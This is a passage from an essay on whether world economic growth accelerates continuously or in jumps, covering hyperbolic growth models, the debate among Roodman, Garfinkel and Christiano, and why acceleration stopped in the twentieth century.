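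years to infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

The table applies this to an economy that now grows by 3% a year.

| B | Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | never |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 333 |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 133 |
| 0.55 | 1.46 | 61 |
| 1 | 2 | 33 |

With a B of 0.55, the economy doubles after 19 years and is then growing 4.4% a year. It reaches ten times its original size after 43 years and a hundred times after 56, when it is growing 38% a year. It then grows from a hundred times its original size to infinity in the next five years.

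As long as B is above zero, the model still reaches infinity, and a smaller B only delays the date. The theory therefore depends mainly on whether B is above zero, though the date depends heavily on its exact value.

### Doomsday on a Friday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department, published the first well-known fit of this equation in *Doomsday*. They began by asking why people should differ from fruit flies in a milk bottle, whose growth slows as they crowd each other. They argued that animals that can't communicate well mostly compete, while people can communicate, form "coalitions" and face nature together, so a larger population may cope better than a smaller one.

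They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted this formula:

population = 179 billion / (years left until doomsday)^0.99

It corresponds to a B of about 1.01, so each doubling uses up half the remaining time. The fit missed the estimates by about 7% on average and put doomsday at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. That date is 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, according to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an article from the university's alumni association. Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his colleagues settled the date informally and then fitted the rest of the formula to it.

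Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that their readers' great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Their serious proposal was to reduce the average family to slightly more than two children. They also ran the formula backwards. It gives a reasonable figure of about 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

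The forecast did well for a generation. Willms pointed out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, world population was ahead of schedule. By then the growth rate had been falling for a quarter of a century, so a curve can match a population's size long after it has stopped matching its growth rate. But for 2010 the formula gives 11 billion people, when there were about 7 billion. For early October 2026, five weeks before doomsday, it gives 1.7 trillion, while the world has a little over 8 billion.

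### Kremer's test on a million years of population

Kremer tested whether larger populations grow faster, using population estimates for 38 dates from one million BCE to 1990. In his simplest regression, each additional billion people adds 0.52 percentage points to annual population growth, and growth is near zero when population is near zero, as the theory predicts. The table compares the regression line with his data at selected dates.

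| Date | Population (millions) | Growth a year until the next date | Growth implied by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, but nearly all of that variation comes from the last two centuries, when population and its growth rate rose together. Errors in the ancient world barely affect that figure, even for 1000 BCE, where the line is too low by a factor of five. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, because random swings cancel out over time, the share fell to 62%.

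He also estimated the exponent, B, from the data instead of fixing it. The weighted estimates were 1.03 for the full period and 1.22 when he stopped at 1960, before the fall in birth rates. The corresponding unweighted estimates were 1.43 and 0.91, so the exact value is uncertain, but all four are well above zero. The relation also holds in the data after 200 BCE and in three other sets of population estimates.

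Kremer argued that random errors in the old figures would bias the data against this result. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth until the next date looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. He also noted that McEvedy and Jones, whose atlas supplied most of his figures, seemed to picture population levelling off between major inventions instead of accelerating smoothly, so they are unlikely to have built his theory into their numbers. Their prehistoric totals are still only estimates, though, and Ben Garfinkel has questioned whether data this poor can support a smooth curve before modern times.

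Kremer also considered whether technological progress might speed up by itself, regardless of population size. To match the population data, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with the cube of the level of technology. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not rise by nearly that much.

### Regions cut off after the ice age

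If population drives invention, isolated regions with more people should have advanced faster. Rising seas at the end of the ice age created a rough natural experiment by flooding land bridges and nearly ending contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer assumed that all five began with similar technology and population densities, so that regions with more land had more people.

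By 1500, the larger a region was, the more advanced its technology. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and then mainland Australia, where foragers had boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had neither of these, nor stone tools with handles, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

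Kremer also used the model to predict population density in 1500. He chose the strength of the feedback so that the model matched the Old World's density, then calculated the densities of the other regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by design) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
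| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The predictions for Australia and Tasmania are good, but the one for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. Matching the Old World also requires a feedback about six times as strong as the one in Kremer's regressions. At that strength, the equation predicts an infinite Old World population in the 1570s, so the match in 1500 depends on that date falling just before the predicted population becomes infinite.

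The ranking itself is better evidence. If population had no effect, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. But those odds assume that nothing else about a large landmass helps. The Old World also had more wild plants and animals suitable for farming, which Jared Diamond later used to explain its lead. Five regions are too few to separate the effect of population from the other advantages of size.

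Tasmania is probably the most informative case. Its people descended from mainland Australians and started with similar tools, but once isolated, the few thousand Tasmanians seem to have struggled even to keep the skills they had. Britain is weaker evidence that contact matters. It fell behind the continent after the sea cut it off around 5500 BCE, and immigrants later brought farming and metalworking.

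### Roodman's histories with chance built in

Roodman used world product instead of population, which he considers a poorer guide to a society's ability to innovate. His main series has 36 estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He left out earlier dates because the numbers are too conjectural. He also suspects that before people had language, new techniques spread no faster than the descendants of their inventors.

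His main innovation was to include chance throughout. Kremer's regressions treat each interval separately and attach an independent error to its growth rate. If growth depends on size, however, shocks have lasting effects. A plague that kills a third of the population leaves fewer people to invent things, which slows growth for generations, while a lucky early invention speeds it up. Roodman therefore added a random disturbance at every moment:

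dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B))dW

The first term is the feedback. The second, with δ, is a constant rate of decay or growth from outside causes. In the third, dW is a tiny random step up or down and σ sets the typical size of the steps. This approach also handles uneven gaps between dates, which matters because the first two dates in the series are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. Roodman also hoped that including chance would make reaching infinity possible rather than certain.

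He chose the exact form of the random term because it makes the equation solvable. Substituting Y^(−B), as in the algebra above, turns it into an equation economists already use for interest rates. But B then controls both the feedback and the size of the shocks, so the model may misjudge how random history was.

Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. AI Impacts' simpler analysis of DeLong's figures implies a similar B, between 0.5 and 0.75. This agreement is only partly reassuring because these studies rely on much the same guesses about ancient population.

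B is lower for output than the value of about 1 that Kremer found for population. In Roodman's series, world product rose a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019, so with a B of 1 the growth rate would also have risen a hundredfold, from about 0.5% a year to 50%.

To show how much depends on luck, Roodman ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BCE many times. In one of 20 such histories the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. The actual historical series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. The median year of explosion is 1527 when the simulations start from 10,000 BCE. When they start from the actual level of output in 2019, it is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Despite this randomness, the probability in the model that growth never explodes is one in 10^69.

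These figures measure uncertainty only if the model is right. The 16-year range shows how precisely the data fix the median date, but it does not allow for a different kind of growth. In his own tests, Roodman found that growth since 1990 had been slower than the model predicted.

The date also depends on the fact that the model infers growth from the size of the economy. By the formula for years to infinity, an explosion 28 years after 2019 requires current growth of about 6.5% a year, but world product grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. If we keep B at 0.55 but start from that measured rate, the date moves to about 2069.

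### When output feeds every input

An equation with one variable doesn't show how the economy produces output, so Roodman also built a version with several inputs. He started from Robert Solow's standard growth model from the 1950s. In that model, people invest part of each year's output in machines and skills, but the economist assumes fixed growth rates for the number of workers and the level of technology, so economic growth settles at a steady pace.

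Roodman let investment raise all the inputs, including labour and technology. His essay for Open Philanthropy gives an example that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input grows from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. The table continues the example for another generation and compares it with an economy whose technology never improves.

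| Generation | Each input | Output | Output with technology fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

With fixed technology, output doubles every generation, which is ordinary exponential growth. With improving technology, it first grows fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold.

The full model adds decay, since machines wear out, people die and skills fade. If the economy starts too small, inputs decay faster than they are replaced, and all of them dwindle. In a Stone Age simulation with plenty of people but little of anything else, starting the other inputs at 0.03117 units produces a long near-standstill and then an explosion around 1800. Starting them at 0.03107 leads to permanent decline. Roodman picked the higher value to make the explosion arrive at about the right time, so its timing is not evidence for the model. The simulation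 does show that one unchanging set of rules can produce thousands of years of near-stagnation followed by a sudden take-off, without a new growth mode.

A common objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. In the model, a number called φ describes how the level of technology affects research. If φ is zero, a given research budget always adds the same amount of technology. If it is −3, doubling the level of technology cuts that amount to an eighth. Roodman gets about −3 when he adapts work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues on American research from 1930 to 2015. With his simulation's settings, the tendency toward explosive growth disappears only if φ is below −9.

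Harder research still makes an enormous difference to the timing. Roodman gives an approximate conversion between the two measures:

φ ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

His historical B of 0.55 corresponds to a φ of about 0.2, meaning that past discoveries made research slightly easier. With a φ of −3, B would be only 0.15, and an economy growing by 3% a year would reach infinite size in about 220 years instead of 61. Both figures assume that a richer world raises more workers, a link that broke down in the twentieth century as birth rates fell.

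Roodman concludes from the model that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than steady growth. If every input responds to output, a constant positive growth rate is almost impossible. This is a fair criticism of models that simply assume steady growth, but a theory of acceleration also has to explain why American income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820.

### Growth that ends in collapse

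Roodman then added natural resources to the model. Sunlight slowly replenishes them, and production uses them up. At first they accumulate, so the take-off comes about a thousand years earlier. Once the economy takes off, it consumes resources much faster than the sun can replace them. The stock plunges, and output collapses with it instead of reaching infinity.

The collapse depends on the simulation's rules staying fixed. Every unit of output does the same damage at the end as at the beginning, so people can't switch to cleaner energy or protect their water supply when they see trouble coming. Roodman offers the simulation as an illustration of how unstable such a system can be, not as a forecast. It shows that a model can reproduce accelerating growth in the past without predicting infinite growth in the future.

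### What a predicted infinity means

Solow once joked that saying a quantity will eventually exceed any bound is quite different from saying it will do so before Christmas. An equation that reaches infinity on a particular date has left out something that becomes important before then. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette write that such points "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", but the equation can't identify what will change. For population, the change was in the number of children people wanted, not the lack of room that von Foerster and his colleagues had joked about.

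The equation predicts infinite output partly because it leaves out delays. It assumes that innovation is a stream of infinitely small improvements that reach everyone instantly and immediately help to produce more, but real inventions take years to develop and spread. With any minimum delay, output stays finite, as it does after every step in the example with generations. Roodman therefore takes the prediction to mean that growth could become very fast without becoming infinite, and he considers artificial intelligence the most plausible cause.

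But delays alone don't make the prediction believable. If the example with generations starts from today's economy, output after five generations is about ten trillion times its current level. That is 43 doublings, and sunlight could power only about 13 at today's energy use per unit of output.

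## Do the data favour separate jumps or continuous acceleration?

Kremer and Roodman both found that growth was faster when the world economy was larger, but a single jump in the growth rate would produce the same result. Suppose the economy did not grow before 1700 and has grown by 2% a year since. Growth would be zero while the economy was small and 2% once it was large, so a regression on the whole period would give an exponent well above zero, even though the growth rate changed only once. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, used an example like this to argue that a fair test has to leave out the Industrial Revolution. If growth accelerates continuously, it should already have been accelerating in the farming era.

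### Was growth accelerating before 1700?

Garfinkel fitted this equation to estimates of world population from 10,000 BCE onwards:

population growth rate = a × population^b

The exponent b works like Roodman's B, so a value of zero means steady exponential growth. With data up to 1700, Garfinkel's estimate of b ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. It became clearly greater than zero only when he included data up to about 1750.

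If longer intervals get more weight, b is clearly above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of the growth recorded between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that interval, the evidence of acceleration disappears until roughly the Industrial Revolution. The interval includes the first farmers, so its growth may reflect a change from foraging to farming rather than a gradual trend.

The range for b is also very wide. Population grew about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700. Its growth rate would have risen twelvefold over that period if the exponent were 0.5, and fallen by nearly two-thirds if it were −0.2. The regression therefore counts against Kremer's exponent of 1, but it can't distinguish acceleration from steady growth.

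Garfinkel puts little weight on it anyway, because he doubts the data. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book. He thinks the regional radiocarbon series are better grounded, and he reads their surges as weak evidence against a smooth acceleration. But he mainly concludes that we know very little about growth rates before modern times.

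Roodman replied in the discussion below Garfinkel's post that what matters is whether the exponent is above zero, not whether it equals 1, because any positive value means acceleration. When Roodman fitted his own model to world population, his exponent was about half Kremer's 1.03, which put it at the top of Garfinkel's range. Garfinkel accepted the criticism and said that, with accurate data, he would want an estimate for 5000 BCE to 1700 that was not significantly below 0.5.

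### Christiano's arithmetic

Paul Christiano preferred a simpler test. If growth did not speed up between the first farmers and the Industrial Revolution, the rate after the year 1 should also fit the ten thousand years before it. He took growth between the years 0 and 1700 to be fivefold. At the same rate, the previous 10,000 years would have brought growth of

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000 times

World product actually grew about 70-fold over those years, if we combine Roodman's starting figure with Maddison's estimate for the year 1. Raising a number to the sixth power magnifies any error in it, so the gap is less decisive than it looks. The table shows the same calculation with other figures.

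| Growth after the year 1 | Growth implied over the previous 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| Fivefold by 1700 (Christiano) | 13,000-fold |
| 3.4-fold by 1700 (Maddison's figures) | 1,400-fold |
| 2.3-fold by 1500 (Maddison's figures) | 270-fold |
| Twofold by 1500 (Christiano's caveat) | 100-fold |

Christiano himself pointed out the last case and called it far more plausible. The population estimate for the year 1 matters most, because raising it increases estimated growth before that date and reduces it afterwards. If 300 million people were alive then, instead of Maddison's 230 million, population grew by about 0.04% a year both before and after. The database that Roodman used to judge the quality of his figures gives a margin of error of 75% either way for that date, so an error of this size is entirely possible.

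Christiano provisionally agreed that the figures for the year 1 are too uncertain to show acceleration, but he did not think this favoured jumps. Without those figures, he argued, we have to rely on what we already found plausible, and he found a growth rate that rises continuously with random ups and downs simpler than one that changes in two sudden steps. He also suspected that people divide history into revolutions partly because of the same guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts.

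The two men also disagreed about how much weight to give the early millennia. If growth tends to speed up after a certain number of doublings, recent centuries should count for more than early ones, because world product doubled about six times in the 10,000 years before the year 1 and nearly eight times between 1700 and 2019. If growth is equally likely to speed up in any century, early centuries should count as much as recent ones.

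### Are foragers, farmers and industrial workers too different for one model?

Garfinkel leans towards separate jumps, mainly because foraging, farming and industrial economies seem to work so differently. Nomadic foragers cannot accumulate much capital, and their numbers may have grown largely through human evolution and changes in climate. Farming economies grew by clearing land, spreading crops and acquiring draught animals, and relied on plants for nearly all their energy. Industrial economies have fossil fuels and organised research.

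In Kremer's theory, growth speeds up mainly because there are more people to have ideas. Garfinkel imagined a much larger Earth in 10,000 BCE, with as many foragers as there are people today. In some versions of the theory, those foragers would soon make faster progress than we do. He admitted that this example stretches the theory unfairly. In Kremer's preferred version, existing technology also helps people invent more, so foragers would lack part of what makes modern growth fast.

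Britain's lead is harder to explain by population size alone. China had perhaps 30 times as many people during the Industrial Revolution, yet economic historians usually find little technological progress there. North and South Korea show how much institutions can matter in modern times. For much of their history, the South's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as the North's, although the two countries had much in common.

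Roodman answered that economists normally count institutions and culture as part of "technology", because they affect how much people can produce. More people can mean more societies trying different arrangements and copying what works. Christiano treated Britain's lead over China as chance, since a gap of a few centuries is small on the scale of ten thousand years. He took China's population surge as a sign that the country might soon have industrialised too. Garfinkel replied that the surge came mostly from American crops and newly cleared land. He cited one set of estimates in which China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and real income per person fell by a quarter. Christiano conceded that the surge looked like a blip, but still thought China might well have begun growing quickly within another 500 years.

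His best objection was that a jump from farming to industry requires many things to change together. Garfinkel had listed seven differences between the two, including energy, transport, education, finance and science. If each raised growth at a different time, total growth would rise gradually. Garfinkel pointed to Robert Allen's account, which connects several of these changes to trade, high wages and cheap coal, though he agreed that such accounts leave something unexplained.

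Christiano found a jump more natural at the start of farming. If a community both finds and grows food, and only the amount it grows increases steadily, its total food supply will grow noticeably faster once farming provides a large share.

### How well do the models fit?

Both of Hanson's models with separate modes miss the data by less than 2% on average, while the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004, misses by 10%. This seems to favour separate modes strongly, but each of his models has eight numbers that can be adjusted to fit the data, and a hyperbola has at most three. The hunting term's two numbers, for example, have to match only a handful of estimates from before about 5000 BCE.

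Extra parameters alone would not explain such a large gap if the errors at Hanson's 54 dates were independent. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a standard way to penalise complicated models, five more parameters are justified if they cut the squared error by about 30%. Hanson's modes cut it by roughly 97%. However, he traces most of the remaining error to swings that last 500 to 1,500 years, so errors at nearby dates tend to go in the same direction. There is room for only 8 to 24 such swings since 10,000 BCE, few enough that a model with eight parameters can fit many accidents of history.

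Roodman pointed out that any curve fits the data if we dismiss every miss as random. A proper model has to specify how errors arise, so that we can check whether the actual misses look random. A plain hyperbola cannot allow for the lasting delay that a plague can cause, whereas Hanson's exponentials can absorb some of these delays because each has its own starting size. The hyperbola's 10% error is therefore evidence against uninterrupted acceleration, a view that neither Roodman nor Christiano defends.

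Roodman's model allows for shocks, but he formally tested it against constant exponential growth throughout history, which nobody in this exchange defended. A direct test would fit continuous acceleration and a series of jumps to the same data, with the same allowance for chance. Christiano predicted, but did not show, that Roodman's model would do better in such a test on China's population record.

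Roodman also checked whether errors in the oldest figures could explain his estimate of 0.55 for B. B fell to 0.49 when he lowered the old figures, by 63% for the earliest and less for later ones, and rose to 0.62 when he raised them in the same graded way. This is reassuring about errors that all point the same way, but it is little help in judging the effect of a mistake in one figure, such as the population in the year 1, which could change when growth appears to speed up.

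### Roodman's surprise test

Roodman also used his model to test whether the Industrial Revolution broke with the past. According to Open Philanthropy's essay, he fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of those paths. He repeated the exercise for other dates between 1600 and 2019, each time using only earlier data.

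If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, in no particular order. But the results for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, even though the later tests included the fast growth before them. Three such results in a row would occur by chance in about 1% of series this long. The four results since 1990 were all low. Roodman concluded that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model predicts.

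A jump would produce this pattern, because growth would first rise by more than the economy's size could explain, then stay level as the economy kept getting larger. The evidence is fairly good because it comes from the centuries with the best data, but it counts mainly against Roodman's version of continuous acceleration. His model treats shocks in different periods as independent, but as Christiano noted, one slow spell often follows another. A model with longer-lasting shocks would produce more runs of high or low results.

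Christiano thought the data since 1500 supported continuous acceleration, because world growth rose over several centuries instead of switching from one rate to another. Garfinkel replied that a real transition needn't look like the sum of two exponentials, since industry spread unevenly and crops from the Americas raised population at the same time. That is reasonable, but it makes jumps harder to test, because a transition that can take centuries and have almost any shape is compatible with most records.

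Roodman's model does much worse with income per person, which barely rose for millennia and then took off. When he fitted it to that series, the median simulated history exploded by 6600 BCE. The model also does poorly over very long periods. When he started it from one million BCE, the chance that growth would ever take off was only about 2%. He suggested that humanity may have been lucky, or that the model leaves out something essential, such as the evolution of language. If language changed how growth worked, even a continuous account would have to include one break.

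Other evidence for breaks comes from total factor productivity. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) argued that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Percentage growth therefore falls between breaks. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it grows by 2% at first but only 1% after 50 years. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) again found that constant amounts fitted better than constant percentages. The breaks support separate jumps, but the constant yearly gains between them conflict with Hanson's idea that growth within each period is exponential.

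### Theories that produce a take-off

Roodman complained that he had seen no compact theory of episodic growth. He wanted a few equations in which the economy's present state determines what happens next, and which produce jumps without the modeller setting their dates. But economists have built such theories for the Industrial Revolution.

*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) assumes that people can make the same product in two ways. The "Malthus" method uses land, labour and capital, while the "Solow" method needs no land. At first, only the Malthus method is worth using. Technology improves, but population grows and living standards stay about the same.

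Whether the Solow method pays depends on its cost. In the usual formula for production with labour and capital, the cost of making one unit is

(r/θ)^θ × (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ) / A

Here w is the wage, r is the cost of using capital, θ is capital's share of costs and A is the productivity of the Solow method. Costs and wages are in units of the product, so the method is worth using once this cost falls to 1. In a Malthusian economy, w and r stay roughly constant, so the cost falls only as A rises. If the cost starts at 8 and A grows by 0.5% a year, the method becomes worthwhile after 416 years. Until then, nobody uses the method, so it has no effect on output. Afterwards, living standards can keep rising, because a larger population no longer has to share a fixed amount of land.

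Hansen and Prescott conclude that the transition is inevitable as long as productivity grows. In their model, steady technical progress can cause an abrupt change in living standards. They assume this progress without explaining it or saying why a method that nobody uses would keep improving.

In Oded Galor and David Weil's "unified growth theory", published in 2000, a larger population produces faster technical progress, as in Kremer's model. Faster progress makes education more valuable, because educated people cope better with new methods. Parents therefore spend more on each child's schooling, and the educated children later speed up progress further. Eventually parents choose to have fewer children, so population growth falls while income per person keeps rising.

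A simplified example shows how this feedback can cause a jump. Suppose technology improves by 0.1% a year for every 100 million people, or three times as fast if they are educated. Parents pay for schooling only when technology improves by more than 0.5% a year. With 490 million people, progress is 0.49% and nobody goes to school. With 510 million, about 4% more, progress reaches 0.51%, so parents start to pay for schooling and progress triples to 1.53%.

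At 300 million people, the same economy could remain either with or without schooling. Progress is 0.3% without schooling, which is too slow to make education worthwhile, and 0.9% with it, which is fast enough for parents to keep educating their children. Chance or local institutions could therefore decide whether the economy takes off early, so the accidents that Garfinkel and many historians emphasise could matter.

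This largely answers Roodman's complaint for one jump. He himself writes that richer models such as Galor and Weil's explain the Industrial Revolution and recent steady growth better than his own. But their theory weakens the contrast between separate jumps and continuous acceleration, since population growth gradually brings the economy to the point where it jumps. Neither theory explains the earlier change from foraging to farming or predicts another jump after industry. Hanson's forecast would need a theory in which the same process keeps producing new growth modes.

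### What difference does the answer make?

Both accounts allow growth to accelerate again. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that past growth fits continuous acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously. If better data ruled that out, he would still expect a good chance of explosive growth this century, based on Hanson's modes. The case would be somewhat weaker, he thinks, and under some of Hanson's projections the change could come as late as the early twenty-second century. He also thinks history may combine gradual acceleration with distinct modes.

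The accounts differ more on how much warning we would get. If acceleration is continuous, growth should rise over decades as the economy gets larger, apart from random slowdowns, so decades of steady growth are evidence against it. In Hanson's account, growth is steady between jumps, so steady growth is little help in predicting when the next jump will come, and the first visible signs might give only about six years' warning.

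Garfinkel thinks that someone fully convinced that growth has come in jumps should put the chance of at least one more above 50%, since growth has already jumped twice. That estimate has no deadline, so it gives little guidance about this century. Roodman puts significant weight on the possibility that all the jumps are behind us. A commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested this could happen if there are only so many transformative inventions to find and people have found most of them over the past 200 years. Growth would then slow towards zero as they run out.

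## Why did growth stop accelerating in the twentieth century?

World economic growth has not accelerated for about sixty years. The two main explanations are that richer families have fewer children, so there are fewer new people to have ideas, and that each further advance takes more researchers than the last.

### When growth peaked

World population growth peaked in 1968. World product also grew fastest in the 1960s, by about 5% a year in DeLong's figures without his adjustment for new goods. Between 2000 and 2019, it grew by about 3.6% a year. Population growth fell from about 2% to 1.2% a year between the two periods, which directly accounts for more than half of the slowdown. Growth in income per person fell less, from about 3% to 2.4% a year.

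AI Impacts extrapolated the trend in world growth from various dates to calculate when it would have reached infinity. From dates between 1300 and 1950, the trend always reached infinity in the late twentieth century. Growth instead fell behind the trend during that century.

Growth in the United States, the leading economy, stopped accelerating much earlier than world growth did. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023). Growth was faster in some decades than in others, but the long-run rate barely changed. World growth kept rising until the 1960s because industry spread to more countries and death rates in poor countries fell before birth rates did.

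### Richer parents, fewer children

In a Malthusian economy, better harvests led to more people and so to more inventors. The demographic transition broke this link. Suppose a country has 40 births and 38 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, so its population grows by 0.2% a year. Clean water and vaccines cut deaths to 15, and population growth rises to 2.5%. A generation or two later, births also fall to 15 and the population stops growing.

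A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to stay the same size. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, cites United Nations figures of 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China and for rich countries on average, and 1.3 for Italy and Spain. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whom Pethokoukis (2026) quotes, think humanity is now probably having too few children to maintain its numbers. According to their abstract, which Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*, most of the fall in fertility has occurred in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. Rising income therefore can't fully explain the fall.

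After the demographic transition, people spend extra output on machines, houses and schooling instead of on more children. Machines such as tractors raise output but don't produce new ideas, so output can double while the number of possible inventors stays the same.

Human biology would soon have ended the acceleration of population growth anyway. In the simplest version of Kremer's model, population growth would have risen from about 2% a year with 3.5 billion people to 4% with 7 billion and 8% with 14 billion. With 30 years between generations, 4% growth requires nearly seven surviving children per woman, and 8% requires 22.

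The timing of the break is harder to explain, because the fall in world population growth after 1968 came too late to cause the slowdown in rich countries' productivity growth through a shortage of researchers. That slowdown began about fifty years ago, according to the magazine Asterisk, but a child born in 1970 could not become a researcher until the 1990s.

Population growth in the twentieth century took place largely in countries that did little research. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) finds that innovation has been far more concentrated than population, with a few countries or a single continent producing over half of all innovation through much of history.

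The number of researchers also kept growing in the countries that did most of the research. According to Jones's figures, research employment grew by 3.2% a year in the United States, 3.3% in Japan and 3.7% in 15 European Union countries between 1981 and 2002. If technology's growth rate were proportional to the number of researchers, it should have roughly doubled over those two decades.

### How many researchers does steady progress take?

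In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the percentage growth in a technology divided by the number of people working on it. They conclude that research productivity is now much lower than it used to be.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. Chipmakers kept up this pace from the 1970s to the 2010s, but their research effort doubled roughly every decade, and by the end they needed 18 times as many researchers to double the number of transistors as they had in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the fall in research productivity at about 6.8% a year.

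The table shows how this works, with effort rounded to one doubling per decade.

| Years since the start | Chip density | Research effort | Growth in density a year | Percentage points of growth per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 35% | 35 |
| 10 | 32 | 2 | 35% | 17.5 |
| 20 | about 1,000 | 4 | 35% | 8.8 |
| 30 | about 33,000 | 8 | 35% | 4.4 |
| 40 | about 1 million | 16 | 35% | 2.2 |

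Each doubling of chip density takes about 15% more researchers than the one before. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, and chipmakers had never added any, each doubling would have taken about 15% longer than the one before. The first would have taken two years and the twenty-first 32 years. After 40 years, chips would have been less than a thousand times as dense as at the start, instead of a million times.

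Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, the next one adds over 30 million times as many transistors as the first did, so needing more researchers is to be expected. Measured by transistors added, each researcher has become far more productive. A similar objection applies to whole economies, where Philippon finds that productivity rises by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. But acceleration means a rising percentage growth rate, so the fall in percentage growth per researcher still helps explain why acceleration stopped.

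### How more research can produce constant growth

Semi-endogenous growth models, in which each further advance takes more research effort, describe this with a formula. In the simplest version, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress:

growth rate of technology = α × researchers / technology^β

Here α is a constant and β measures how quickly advances get harder. Growth is constant when the number of researchers rises just fast enough to offset the extra difficulty:

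growth rate of technology = growth rate of researchers / β

Jones takes a β of about 3 from the case studies by Bloom and colleagues. With that value, technology grows by 1% a year if the number of researchers grows by 3%. Growth also returns to this rate after a disturbance. If technology temporarily grew by 2% a year, the difficulty of further advances would rise by about 6% a year, twice as fast as the number of researchers, and growth would slow again.

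Roodman found steady growth almost impossible to explain when every input responds to output. It is much easier to explain once economies no longer add more people as they get richer. The table shows what different combinations of these assumptions imply.

| Number of researchers | If each percentage gain takes the same effort | If each percentage gain takes more effort |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Steady growth | Slowing growth |
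| Growing at a steady rate | Accelerating growth | Steady growth |
| Growing in response to output | Accelerating growth | Accelerating growth, unless difficulty rises too steeply |

The right-hand column suggests that growth could have stopped accelerating when extra output stopped leading to more people, which moved the economy from the bottom row to the middle one.

America's steady 2% also depended on several changes that can't continue for ever. Jones divides growth in income per person since the 1950s like this:

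| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of the population in work | 0.2 |
| A larger share of resources going into research | 0.7 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth, which supplies more researchers | 0.3 |

Average schooling rose by a little under one year per decade, but has nearly stopped rising. Spending on ideas rose from about 1% of the economy in the 1930s to more than 6%, though this includes software, songs and films. Talent was also put to better use, partly because professions opened to more people. The share of American doctors, lawyers and managers who were white men fell from 94% in 1960 to 60% in 2010.

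Only the last source of growth in the table can continue indefinitely, and only if population keeps growing. Jones therefore thinks long-run growth might be about 0.3% a year, although he warns that the contributions are less certain than they look. Total factor productivity growth in American private business has already slowed, from 1.1% a year between 1990 and 2003 to 0.6% between 2003 and 2022. Research employment also grew more slowly after 2002 in the United States, Europe and Japan.

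### Are ideas the problem?

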